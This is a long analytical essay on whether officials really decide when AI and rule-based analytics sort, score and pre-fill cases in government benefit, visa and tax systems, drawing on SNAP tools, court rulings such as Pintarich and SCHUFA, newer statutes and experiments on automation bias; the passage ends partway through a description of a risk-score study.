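# Human oversight of AI analytics placed around government systems of record

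## What a system of record is and how analytics are placed around it

Governments keep their official files on benefits, visas, court cases and taxes in large case systems. Entries in these systems cause payments to go out, visas to be issued and debts to fall due. In recent years agencies have begun to place other software around the case systems to sort cases, score them for risk, summarise them, recommend what to do with them or draft the reasons for decisions. Some of this software uses machine learning and some follows fixed rules. The agencies that buy it usually give an assurance that an official still decides. It is hard to tell whether that is true in practice, because the official's name will be on the decision either way.

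A system of record is the official case system whose entries an agency treats as authoritative. Copies may exist elsewhere, but only one store holds the official version, as the *system of record* entry in the Society of American Archivists' dictionary of archival terms explains. Examples include the database in which a US state keeps its food-assistance cases and the one in which Canada's immigration department keeps its visa files. An analytic layer is a tool that reads from a system of record and sorts, scores, summarises or recommends, but is not itself the official record. *Strengthening Signal Identification in Government Operations*, a white paper from Civix, which sells software to governments, describes placing AI on top of an agency's existing data and leaving the underlying systems unchanged.

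The authority of record is the official or body whose act the law treats as the decision, even if that official or body had little effect on the result. A person or tool decides in practice if a different input from that person or tool would have changed the outcome. An official and a tool can both decide in practice in the same case, if the outcome depended on both the software's flag and how the official interpreted it.

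### One claim, from application to recorded decision

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, once called food stamps) helps roughly 36 million Americans buy food, according to Suzanne Blake's Newsweek article *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*. The states run it under rules from the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). Maximus, a contractor that sells states tools for checking SNAP cases, explains where errors come from by pointing to mismatches, such as when an applicant's pay stubs show slightly different earnings from the figure she gives in conversation.

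Her application is first entered in the state's eligibility system, which is the system of record. An eligibility worker must then interview her, and USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* tells states to schedule the interview soon enough for an eligible household to take part in the program within 30 days of filing. The limit for urgent cases is seven days. Under Connecticut's guidance, once the application is in the system, the worker tries twice to reach the applicant by phone and, if that fails, sends a notice asking her to call. The worker also checks the documents, settles which income figure is right, works out whether the household qualifies and for how much, and enters the result. That entry decides the case, and the benefits or the denial follow from it.

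State staff later review a sample of cases for accuracy, and federal staff re-review about half of those, according to the State of Michigan. The reviews produce the state's payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. Most of these errors are honest mistakes by claimants or caseworkers, so the rate is a poor measure of fraud, though politicians often treat it as one.

SNAP's rules are unusually clear about who has authority over the record. Under USDA's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), only public employees hired through a merit system may interview applicants, determine eligibility or act on a change that could affect benefits. Contractors may scan documents, run data matches and, with approval, help people fill in forms. They may not enter data into any field of the eligibility system that could affect eligibility or the size of the benefit,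 and the state must set the system's permissions to prevent it. USDA attributes the rule to past problems when states used private contractors in certification. It says cases passed through too many hands and many of the contractors knew too little about the program, which hurt both the federal government and applicants.

So the law allows only a particular class of person to decide, and the software enforces this restriction field by field. The rule does not cover anything that happens to the case before that person acts.

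### Five ways a layer can act on the claim

States have a strong financial reason to place analytics around their systems of record. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law of 2025, will make most states with a payment error rate of 6% or more pay between 5% and 15% of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to cover in full. The national rate in fiscal 2025 was 10.62%, according to Blake. Florida's is 12.97%, and WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026) puts the possible cost to the state at $1 billion. Florida's legislature set aside $4 million for data analytics and machine learning and gave the agency until September 1 to find a vendor. The Urban Institute and APHSA, the national association of human services agencies, surveyed the states in May and June 2026. Of the 39 that answered, 32 were using or considering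 AI or automation to reduce the error rate, and 16 already had tools that flag high-risk cases for extra review.

The simplest use of such a tool is triage, which means sorting cases by expected risk or complexity before an official opens them. This can determine whether anyone looks at an applicant's claim again. Nevada has bought a triage product from SAS. According to the vendor (SAS, 2026), it analyses the state's benefit determinations and produces monthly scores showing which are most likely to be wrong, so that staff can start with cases where an error is probable and the sum at stake is large. Michigan's tool, the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant (MiCARA), works earlier, before a worker approves the case.

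If the mismatch in our applicant's income gives her a high score, she may face more questions and a longer wait. If it gives her a low score, nobody reviews her case, and any underpayment goes uncorrected. In both cases, the software has made no recommendation that an official could accept or refuse. SAS, the vendor, reports that Nevada's caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments from the first two months' results. That figure covers only overpayments, and it is not compared with how much the same staff would have found in the same hours by picking cases in their usual way.

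A layer can also select what the official sees once the case is open. Maximus promises that workers can concentrate on matters of judgment "instead of hunting through case files", and this does save time for workers whose caseloads are too heavy to read in full. But a worker who stops searching the file sees the discrepancy that the software found and may miss the employer's letter that explains it. If the flag says only "income discrepancy", she has to redo the check herself or take it on trust. In July 2026, the ACLU of Michigan made a public-records request, *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026), asking the state whether staff can view the tool's reasoning or only its output.

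The SNAP tools that come closest to recommending an outcome do so implicitly. USDA's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a memo to state agencies, lists a bot in Georgia that prepares certain renewals when the household has supplied electronic documents for everything it reported. The bot fills in the information, compares it with what the eligibility system already holds and flags mismatches. A merit worker then reviews the case and renews it. A renewal that arrives complete and without flags is in effect a recommendation to approve, even if the worker's screen doesn't say so, and a busy worker will probably read it that way.

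The screen itself can also limit an official's options. SNAP already restricts contractors this way, through permissions that keep them out of eligibility fields, and a state could technically use similar means on officials. For example, our applicant's worker might be unable to approve the claim until she has cleared the income flag, or she might have to write a justification for approving but not for requesting more documents. She would keep the authority of record but lose part of the choice. Such limits can be benign. Route Fifty's *Nonprofit playbook looks to help SNAP leaders manage payment error rates* (2026) covers a guide from the nonprofit U.S. Digital Response, which advises states to design their systems so that accurate work is easier and mistakes are harder to make. But limits cause problems in unusual cases that the designers did not foresee, when the blocked option is the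 right one.

Finally, a tool can write text or data into the record. New Mexico has bots that collect information from hospitals, a chatbot or a client portal, enter it into the eligibility system, add case notes and create a task for a caseworker. Michigan Advance's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state uses character recognition to read documents such as pay stubs and enter their contents, which a person then verifies. A Texas bot compares death records with the eligibility system. When it finds a perfect match for a one-person household, it updates the case so that a notice of adverse action goes out, which is the letter that announces a cut or an end to benefits. USDA's description of the Georgia renewals includes a review by a merit worker, but its description of the Texas bot doesn't mention one.

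Once a tool writes into the system of record, it is hard to keep the analytics layer separate from the record. If the scanner misreads our applicant's pay stub, the wrong figure becomes the official one. The worker starts from that figure, and any tool that later scores the case uses it as a fact about the applicant.

USDA uses a different distinction. It describes bots such as those in Texas and New Mexico as following fixed rules without discretion, and a state need only notify the department of them as a major change. A tool that uses machine learning, or that flags case material for review beyond the standard process, needs approval before it goes live. The state must explain how it will limit bias, how the tool will change the duties of merit staff, and how it will audit the tool's individual actions if someone appeals. This approach ranks software sensibly by how predictable it is but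 less well by how close it comes to the decision, since a simple bot can send the notice while a sophisticated model may only reorder a queue.

### What agencies promise and what critics doubt

Agencies and vendors say that the software provides insight while people keep authority over decisions. Civix's *Balancing Innovation and Trust* says that the software brings up signals and priorities, while "authority remains with human decision makers". A spokesperson for Michigan's health department said in a statement quoted by Blake that "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". Officials in Nevada and West Virginia, which is installing the same SAS product, also say that their systems assist caseworkers and do not replace them.

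There is a decent case for the promise. David Knezek, the Michigan department's chief operating officer, told state senators that his staff can review only a relatively small number of cases by hand, while the tool can read every case before the money goes out. Catching an error then spares the household a later demand for repayment. In SNAP, the law also supports the promise, because only merit staff may determine eligibility.

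Critics answer that the official's role can become nominal. The business scholar Michael Santoro argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* (2026) that people often only review outputs at the end, after earlier choices about goals, data and trade-offs have already shaped them. He uses the term "oversight fallacy" for attaching accountability to the visible outcome when the real discretion lies in the design. The scholar Ben Green has made a related critique of policies that rely on human oversight. Santoro's main illustration is an invented city platform that sets its own intermediate goals. He grants that older tools, which flagged risks or ranked options for an official, kept the judgment visible. Michigan's case reader, as the state describes it, looks much more like these older tools. His argument therefore applies to the SNAP tools only if flags, queues and screens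 narrow the official's choice enough to matter, which he does not try to measure.

Lawyers who represent claimants worry about more ordinary failures. Michele Gilman, a law professor at the University of Baltimore, told Michigan Advance that human reviewers will defer too much to AI systems unless they know the systems' limits. Her example was Michigan's earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, which led to fraud charges against more than 40,000 people in two years. The state's auditor general reviewed 22,000 of the cases and found no fraud in 93% of them. Gilman said people could appeal to a human, but the review meant little because nobody could explain the system's determinations. Kevin De Liban, who sued Arkansas over an algorithm that set hours of home care under Medicaid, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that for more than a year and a half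 the state had nobody on staff who could explain how the algorithm worked.

The ACLU of Michigan points out that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not count as a payment error under the new law, so a state can improve its error rate while eligible families go without benefits. *Accuracy Assistant helps states improve the accuracy of benefit issuance* describes a Maximus product that builds risk profiles from patterns in historical errors. If those are payment errors, the product will have little data on families the state should have paid but did not. An official who is warned about possible overpayments but never about possible wrongful denials keeps all her formal powers, but the warnings press her only toward paying less.

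Much of this dispute comes from the two sides discussing different things. Michigan's statement concerns the authority of record and may be entirely correct, while the critics are talking about who decides in practice. Both could be right about the same claim if the specialist is responsible for a denial that the flag in fact determined. The states have not published enough to show how often that happens. According to the figures Blake relays, MiCARA conducted 17,500 reviews in three months and identified $150,000 in potential errors, but the state has not disclosed how often it flags a case wrongly. Nevada says its tool has caused no erroneous denials or delays, but so far there is only the state's own word for this.

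### Two offices with the same override rate

An override is an official's decision that departs from the tool's recommendation, and the override rate is the share of recommendations that officials override. Although this rate is the natural way to check whether officials use their own judgment, it is unsafe to infer rubber-stamping from a very low rate or independent judgment from a higher one, as people tend to do.

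Two hypothetical offices each handle 1,000 cases and follow the tool's recommendation in 95% of them, so both have an override rate of 5%. If we also knew what the officials would have done without the tool, we might find that those in the first office would have reached the recommended result anyway in 94% of cases, and those in the second in only 70%.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
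| Decisions that match the recommendation, with the tool | 950 | 950 |
| Decisions that would have matched it without the tool | 940 | 700 |
| Fewest decisions the tool can have changed | 10 | 250 |
| Most it can have changed, if the only outcomes are approve and deny | 110 | 350 |

In the second office, 950 decisions match the recommendation and only 700 would have matched without the tool, so the tool changed at least 250. The true number may be higher, because in some of the 50 overrides the official might have reached the recommended result alone, but the tool led her away from it. If that happened in all 50, they would also count as changed decisions, and another 50 cases would have had to move towards the recommendation to keep the total at 950, making 350 changed decisions in all. Even then, the ranges for the two offices do not overlap. The tool in effect determined the outcome in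 at least a quarter of the second office's cases, although the override logs of the two offices look exactly the same.

This does not show that oversight works in the first office either. Its officials mostly agreed with the tool, so we know little about whether they would catch a serious mistake. To find out, someone would have to change the tool's recommendation and see whether the officials' decision changes with it.

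The figures also don't show whether the 250 changed decisions were improvements. If the tool is more accurate than the officials, it makes sense for them to follow it. Automation bias means following a machine's advice more than its quality warrants, so detecting it requires knowing how good the advice was as well as how often officials followed it. Selective adherence is a different failure, in which people follow advice when it fits their prior beliefs or stereotypes and ignore it otherwise. A worker who accepts every warning about applicants with poor English and dismisses the same warning about everyone else could have a healthy-looking override rate of 20% or 30%. Where the analytics layer triages cases or selects what the official sees, there may be no recommendation to override, and therefore no override rate to measure.

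The log does not show what the official would have done without the tool, and the available kinds of evidence differ mostly in how closely they can estimate this. Legal texts provide no estimate, but they establish who holds the authority of record and what that person is legally expected to do, which gives a standard for testing practice. Experiments come closest because a researcher can show the same case with advice, without it, or with deliberately wrong advice, but the participants may be students or members of the public with nothing at stake. Field trials and natural experiments compare real decisions by officials who had the tool with those by officials who did not. They can measure how much a tool changed outcomes on average, but usually not which decisions it changed.

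Override records cover whole caseloads in ordinary working conditions, but they have the gap that the two offices illustrate. Interviews can fill some of that gap, to the extent that officials know why they agreed and will admit it. Court files and inquiries can show what a particular decision rested on, sometimes through internal documents that an agency would never have published. But people sue, and governments hold inquiries, when something has gone wrong, so these sources are good for showing how an official's role became nominal, but not how often this happens.

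## What the law requires before a decision counts as human

Two rules about who must make an official decision matter most here. Both are common to countries with English-style legal systems, and courts applied them long before agencies had software. The first is that an official may not hand a statutory power to someone else without legal authority. The second is that an official with discretion, meaning a lawful choice between outcomes, may not commit in advance to how she will use it. She may follow a policy, but she must stay willing to depart from it when a case calls for that.

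The rule on delegation still lets large agencies function, as the facts of the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) show. Australian law gives the Commissioner of Taxation the power to cancel interest on a late tax bill. One person could not handle all the requests, so the Commissioner delegated the power to the office of Deputy Commissioner, and Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, had authority to use it in the Deputy's name. Everyone in this arrangement is a person, but a statute can allow a computer program to take a person's place, as Australia's law on business names does.

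A tool that only recommends is given no formal power to decide, so using it rarely breaks the delegation rule. Its use is more likely to break the rule on discretion. If a manager told staff to refuse every request with a risk score above 80, she would be binding their discretion, and it should make no difference whether she did so in a memo or in code.

This helps only where the official has a choice. The food-assistance applicant described earlier is entitled to benefits if her household qualifies, and the worker mostly judges facts, such as which income figure is right. She would do better to complain that nobody weighed her evidence.

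### A letter nobody had decided to send

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel all the interest. Celantano, a tax officer, keyed details into a template for bulk letters, and the system sent Pintarich a letter in which the office agreed to accept A$839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 as a payout figure that included interest. Celantano had not read the letter. He later testified that the sentence about interest should not have been there, and that he had made no decision on the interest because he thought, wrongly, that the sum was above his authority.

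Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed from his bank and paid on time. In 2016 the tax office took up his request again and cancelled only a small part of the interest.

All three appeal judges agreed that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But two held that the office had made no decision to cancel the interest. In their view, a decision needs both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward act that expresses it, and Celantano had never reached a conclusion about the interest. They accepted that this might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they can rely on official letters, but they thought such cases would be rare.

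Justice Kerr dissented. He would have looked at whether the conduct fell within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take it for a decision. He pointed out that Australian departments already used automated systems for bulk decisions, so he doubted such cases would stay rare. He thought the usual picture of a decision as the product of human thought "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". The High Court refused to hear a further appeal in October 2018 because the appeal had too little prospect of success, as The Tax Institute (2018) reported.

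The majority's test protected the agency from the effects of its own software, at the expense of the man who had believed the letter. A claimant might use the same test to argue that an automated notice cutting her benefits was not a decision either, though the majority allowed that the test may not suit every issue. The test rules out only decisions in which no official reached a conclusion. An official who sees a high score, thinks "that is high" and clicks "deny" has reached a conclusion and expressed it, even if she would have concluded something else without the score. Canadian judges have heard related complaints about Chinook, a tool that the country's visa officers use.

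### When the score is the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down safeguards.

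The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, has greatly narrowed the exemption created by the word "solely", which seems to cover almost every government tool because an official usually acts last. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the company what it held on her, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

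The CJEU rejected that defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to cover calculating a score, and SCHUFA's scoring was plainly automated. The effects were significant because the referring German court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, a poor score leads to refusal in almost all cases. Producing the score is therefore already an automated decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it, even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

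The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation of the scoring logic from SCHUFA, and the bank generally would not have one to give her.

If a European benefits agency used a risk score like the ones American states are buying, it would be calculating the score automatically from personal data, so the dispute would be about how much officials rely on the score and how it affects claimants. If officials refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the score itself is probably the decision under the SCHUFA reasoning, even if an official signs the refusal. A score that only moves a file up the queue for review is a harder case, because a court would have to find that the extra questions or the longer wait significantly affect the claimant. A court could find this much more easily if the agency stops the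 claimant's payments during the review.

Measuring reliance requires looking at the bad scores separately. A tool might recommend denying 100 of 1,000 claims. If officials deny 98 of those 100, and also deny 100 of the 900 that the tool recommends approving, they have overridden it in 102 cases. An agency could present that override rate of about 10% as healthy independence. But only two of the 100 claimants whom the tool marked for denial got their benefits. The German court's finding was about this second kind of figure, the outcomes for people with poor scores.

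As with the two hypothetical offices, even that figure does not prove that the score caused the refusals. The CJEU's phrase "a determining role" sounds causal, but the court accepted the rate of refusals after poor scores as showing that the score played such a role. A claimant can therefore meet the test without proving that the tool decided in practice, and the test could apply to a tool whose users merely agree with it. Erring in that direction seems reasonable, since claimants cannot find out what officials would have done without the tool.

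Governments differ from banks in two relevant ways. First, an agency that builds its own score knows how it works, so the gap that worried the judges is smaller, though it returns if a vendor keeps the method secret. Second, a government can get a law passed to authorise a score that counts as an automated decision, provided that people can at least obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. The law must also require sound statistical methods and measures against errors and discrimination. Governments can therefore still use such scores under the ruling, but an agency needs more than an internal guideline saying that staff make the final decision.

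### The Austrian job-seeker score

Austria's courts have applied the ruling to AMAS, a system the country's Public Employment Service developed to estimate a job seeker's chance of finding work from characteristics such as age, gender, education, health, care duties and past employment. According to *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), a judgment of Austria's Supreme Administrative Court (Verwaltungsgerichtshof), the system sorts people into groups with high, medium or low prospects, and advisers use the result as the starting point for planning support. The system does not account for motivation, debt, addiction or housing.

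In August 2020 the data protection authority banned the system from January 2021 unless the service could show a proper legal basis. The service's guidelines gave advisers the final say, but the authority argued that nobody outside the service could enforce them. It also feared that advisers with shorter appointments would routinely adopt the score. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, reasoning that whether staff misuse a score is a separate matter from whether the data processing is lawful. The Supreme Administrative Court annulled this judgment in December 2023, two weeks after the SCHUFA ruling, and sent the case back.

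On 1 September 2025 the lower court sided with the employment service again. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, an article in a marketing trade publication, the judges distinguished SCHUFA because advisers have real authority. An adviser interviews the job seeker before settling the assessment and can change the group, and the system cannot overwrite her correction. She can see an explanation of the score and ask a colleague to check whether it is plausible. Each office also monitors how often advisers make changes, so that managers can step in if advisers routinely accept the scores. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) adds that the court allowed no further ordinary appeal, though the authority could still bring an extraordinary one.

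These safeguards are much more specific than a general promise that people decide. But the court based its confidence on training, instructions and monitoring arrangements. It found "no indications" that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite the guidelines. The compulsory rollout planned for January 2021 never took place, so experience was limited to a pilot. A count of how often advisers moved people out of the low group would have been better evidence, and a comparison with advisers who had not seen the score would have been even better. The stakes were moderate because people in the low group could still get 90% to 95% of the support measures, though not the expensive specialised training.

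### The newer rules

Several governments have written more detailed requirements since the GDPR.

| Rule | When it applies | What it requires | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A significant decision rests solely on automated processing, which can include a score | An exception must apply, with safeguards such as human intervention | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision has no meaningful human involvement | Information, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest | In force since 5 February 2026 |
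| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The tool serves a use that the Act lists as high-risk | A design that lets people understand, override and stop the tool | High-risk duties postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| US memo M-25-21 | The tool's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects | Human oversight, along with testing, monitoring and appeals | Compliance deadline passed in April 2026 |
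| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A federal decision is likely to have a high or very high impact | Specific points of human intervention and a human final decision | In force; wording here from the 2021 version |

Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, so a signature alone should not be enough. Anyone judging whether involvement was meaningful must consider how much the decision relied on profiling. The Act doesn't define the phrase further, but ministers may, with Parliament's approval, make regulations that define it or declare that a given kind of case does or does not have meaningful involvement. A future government could therefore decide by regulation that a brief check is enough.

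The Act also made it less important whether a decision counts as human. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. A British agency may now fully automate many significant decisions if it tells people, lets them respond and offers human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, which will matter for disability benefits. The rules do not apply to decisions made before February 2026. The data protection regulator opened a consultation on its new guidance in March 2026.

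The same Act sets a much looser standard for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would fall outside the rule if an officer could have intervened, even if the officer never looked at it. For ordinary agencies, someone must be meaningfully involved in taking the decision.

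Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers the AI tool rather than the individual decision. Developers must build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret their output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits and examining visa applications. The duties now start in December 2027 for these uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 14 goes further than the older laws by naming automation bias, but officials who are aware of the bias can still have it.

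In the United States, an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office, M-25-21, treats a federal tool as high-impact if its output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on someone's rights or safety. This wording is sensible because it can cover a tool even when a person signs the decision. The memo does not govern the states' own SNAP tools. An older law on computer matching separately requires agencies to verify a match before acting on it.

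Federal agencies had a year to bring high-impact tools into compliance or stop using them. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) reports that the government's inventory, as updated on 13 April 2026, lists 3,611 uses of AI, of which agencies class 445, or about one in eight, as high-impact. These totals don't show what officials do with the tools' output. Agencies also classify their own tools, so an agency that believes a tool's score merely informs staff has a reason not to class that tool as high-impact.

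Canada's directive is the plainest of the five. The 2021 version requires a person to make the final decision whenever the likely impact is high or very high. This establishes who has the formal authority to decide, but a person who adopts every one of the system's recommendations would still comply.

### Green's two objections

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, doubts that any of this wording can ensure effective human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that mandate or recommend human oversight of public-sector algorithms. Twenty, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found the documents by searching recent legislation and the literature, and by collecting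 material on two controversial kinds of American risk tool, for criminal justice and for child welfare. Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion are about those tools, so the sample doesn't represent policies worldwide, though his argument doesn't depend on the proportions.

His first objection is that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions miss most contested tools, because a person already makes the final decision, and they give agencies an incentive to add a person with only a nominal role. He reads the research as showing that discretion does not help much either, because people are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad and tend to override it in the wrong cases. He finds that the policy documents do not define "meaningful" involvement but repeatedly mention three elements, which are that the official can disagree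 with the tool, understands it, and considers all the relevant information. He argues that the power to disagree is already common and has not improved outcomes, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that training reduces automation bias but does not remove it.

The other objection, made by Green, is that requiring a person in the process makes officials and the public feel safe adopting a tool they would otherwise reject, and moves blame for its errors from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. When facial recognition led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

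Green's best example is a criminal case, *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts reoffending, so long as they kept their discretion and the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Comparing the sentences a judge would impose with and without the score is the right way to find out whether the tool decided in practice. But as Green points out, it makes little sense to allow a score only if it never changes a sentence, because such a score can't improve sentencing.

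Green rejects the conclusion that the human could simply be removed, and would instead have agencies justify a tool publicly before they adopt it. He also concedes some points in favor of oversight. He writes that how much better it could get is an open empirical question. Asking people for a preliminary judgment before they see the algorithm's suggestion can improve results, and in one evaluation child-welfare staff overrode many of a tool's errors.

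A defender can add that much of the evidence concerns average predictive accuracy. An official may be worse than the model at estimating risk across a thousand cases and still notice that the file in front of her belongs to a different person with the same name. Claimants also need someone who can hear them and has the power to correct a mistake, so there is a reason to have an official even if her overrides do not improve average accuracy.

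This answers the first objection well, at least for errors visible in the file, but leaves the second mostly unanswered. If officials can catch some obvious mistakes, that is a reason to keep officials involved, but it does not make an inaccurate score fit for use or show that they will catch mistakes hidden in the score. An agency that relies on its staff to make a weak tool safe should have to show that they do so under their actual caseloads. None of the rules in the table requires such proof for a decision to be lawful.

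### Software as an unpublished rule

These laws are mostly written for an official who receives a recommendation and then chooses. But software can also limit the choices she may make or the reasons she may give. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Eli Talbert, 2026) argues that such a system, if mandatory, can work as a binding rule that the agency never published. Talbert is a data scientist and US Army Reserve officer, writing in a personal capacity.

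His main example is the Electronic Claims Analysis Tool (eCAT) of the Social Security Administration, which pays federal disability benefits. Examiners must use eCAT when they make the initial decision on a claim. Its screens and required fields take them through the five steps that a regulation sets for deciding whether someone is disabled. eCAT then uses their answers to produce a standard document, the Disability Determination Explanation, which becomes the agency's official account of the decision and a key part of the record that judges later review.

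So the software affects both the reasoning and the evidence of the reasoning. If the law allows a line of argument but the screens leave no room for it, the argument will not appear in the explanation. A judge will at most see that it is missing, and cannot tell whether the examiner rejected it or never had the option. Talbert cites a change in version 9.0 of eCAT that stopped examiners from inadvertently using Medical-Vocational Rule 204.00 to direct a determination. The agency changed the software's configuration but not the regulation.

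American agencies must usually publish a binding rule in draft and take comments before adopting it. Rules about internal procedure are exempt, and courts look at whether a measure binds in practice. Talbert would treat software as a possible rule when three conditions hold together:

- officials must use it in decisions about benefits, liberty or other protected interests;
- its structure limits legally permissible reasoning across cases;
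- that structure becomes part of the record that courts review.

According to Talbert, an examiner cannot adjust eCAT's structure for the case in front of her, because the Social Security Administration fixed it before she opened the file. Talbert makes this point in reply to the agency's possible defence that eCAT merely organises individual decisions. The objection is close to the old rule against binding discretion in advance, except that the agency does the binding and the examiner may not notice.

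The argument is stronger than the example. The word "inadvertently" suggests that the change to eCAT may have stopped a mistake, in which case the software was enforcing the regulation rather than altering it. Talbert gives no figure for how many claims came out differently. Claimants who appeal get a fresh decision from an administrative law judge, who can take new evidence and is not bound by the examiner's explanation. But this doesn't help those who give up after the first refusal.

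He acknowledges that immigration detention offers a clearer case. Immigration and Customs Enforcement removed the option to recommend release from its risk assessment tool, and one study he cites estimated that this cut releases by half.

Caputo, of Johns Hopkins University, proposes something similar for models. He would require an agency to hold a new public process when an update to an AI system in effect amends the rule the system applies. This would cover updates that change which cases the model flags but leave every option on the official's screen. Talbert's test would probably not apply to a triage score such as Nevada's, because the score blocks no line of reasoning and need not appear in the explanation of any decision, even if it determines which families' benefits the state checks again.

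## Experiments on how officials use algorithmic advice

The rules on human oversight are based on the assumption that officials who can reject a tool's advice will do so when it is wrong. Researchers can test this by giving people the same cases and randomly varying the advice. Suppose 200 eligibility workers judge the file of our food-assistance applicant, whose pay stubs don't quite match what she said in her interview. A computer randomly picks 100 of the workers to see a warning that her income is probably too high. If 60 of those workers deny the claim and 35 of the others do, the warning added about 25 denials. The two groups should otherwise differ only by chance, and those differences have little effect on the result when there are enough workers.

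Researchers vary different parts of an experiment to answer different questions. To test whether people defer to machines in particular, they can show everyone the same warning but tell half that it came from an algorithm and half that it came from an experienced colleague. To test for selective adherence, they can keep the warning the same and change only the applicant's name. To test whether workers catch mistakes, they have to make some warnings wrong.

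People often confuse whether officials trust computers more than colleagues with whether they believe false warnings. A worker who believes a false warning as readily from a colleague as from a computer shows no special deference to machines, but a family still loses its benefits when the worker acts on that warning.

### Three Dutch studies

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) tested for both automation bias and selective adherence in the Netherlands. In their first study, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the human expert, so the researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

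Their second study, with 904 participants, produced the same result. It also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants showed selective adherence: they were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The effect was similar when the prediction came from a human expert. The algorithm therefore made people neither more nor less prejudiced than an expert's advice did, although agencies often buy such tools hoping for more neutral decisions.

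The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. They again found no automation bias, and this time they found no selective adherence either. They ran the study shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which public authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory outcomes, and they suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

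That is plausible, but the study can't confirm it, because nobody had given civil servants the same test before the scandal. Civil servants may simply differ from the earlier participants. They may also have guessed why a researcher was asking them about a minority teacher that year, and answered more carefully than they would at work. Even if the explanation is right, an agency could not count on the effect lasting after news coverage of the scandal ended.

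The result on automation bias held in all three studies, but Alon-Barkat and Busuioc compared an algorithm's advice with a human expert's. They could show that people did not defer more to the algorithm, but people might still have deferred too much to both. Before a benefits agency installs a risk score, its caseworkers usually have no advice, so a comparison with no advice would reveal more about whether the score determines decisions in practice.

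### Better estimates, but not better decisions

Many official decisions involve more than estimating a risk. A judge deciding whether to hold a defendant until trial must weigh the chance that he will flee or reoffend against his liberty. Supporters of risk scores argue that a score improves the judge's estimate and leaves the weighing to her.

Ben Green, whose objections to oversight policies appeared in the last section, tested this claim with the computer scientist Yiling Chen in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2021). They recruited 2,140 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. About half considered whether to detain defendants before trial, and the rest considered whether to refuse government loans for home improvements. Some participants saw a risk score as a percentage,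 without any recommendation.

If people refuse more loans after seeing a score, they may now think the applicants riskier, or they may have become less willing to accept the same risk. Comparing decisions with and without the score would not have shown which had happened. So Green and Chen had about three-quarters of the participants make decisions and the rest estimate the risk for the same defendants and applicants. They used the average estimate as a stand-in for what the deciders believed, because asking the deciders directly would have drawn their attention to risk.

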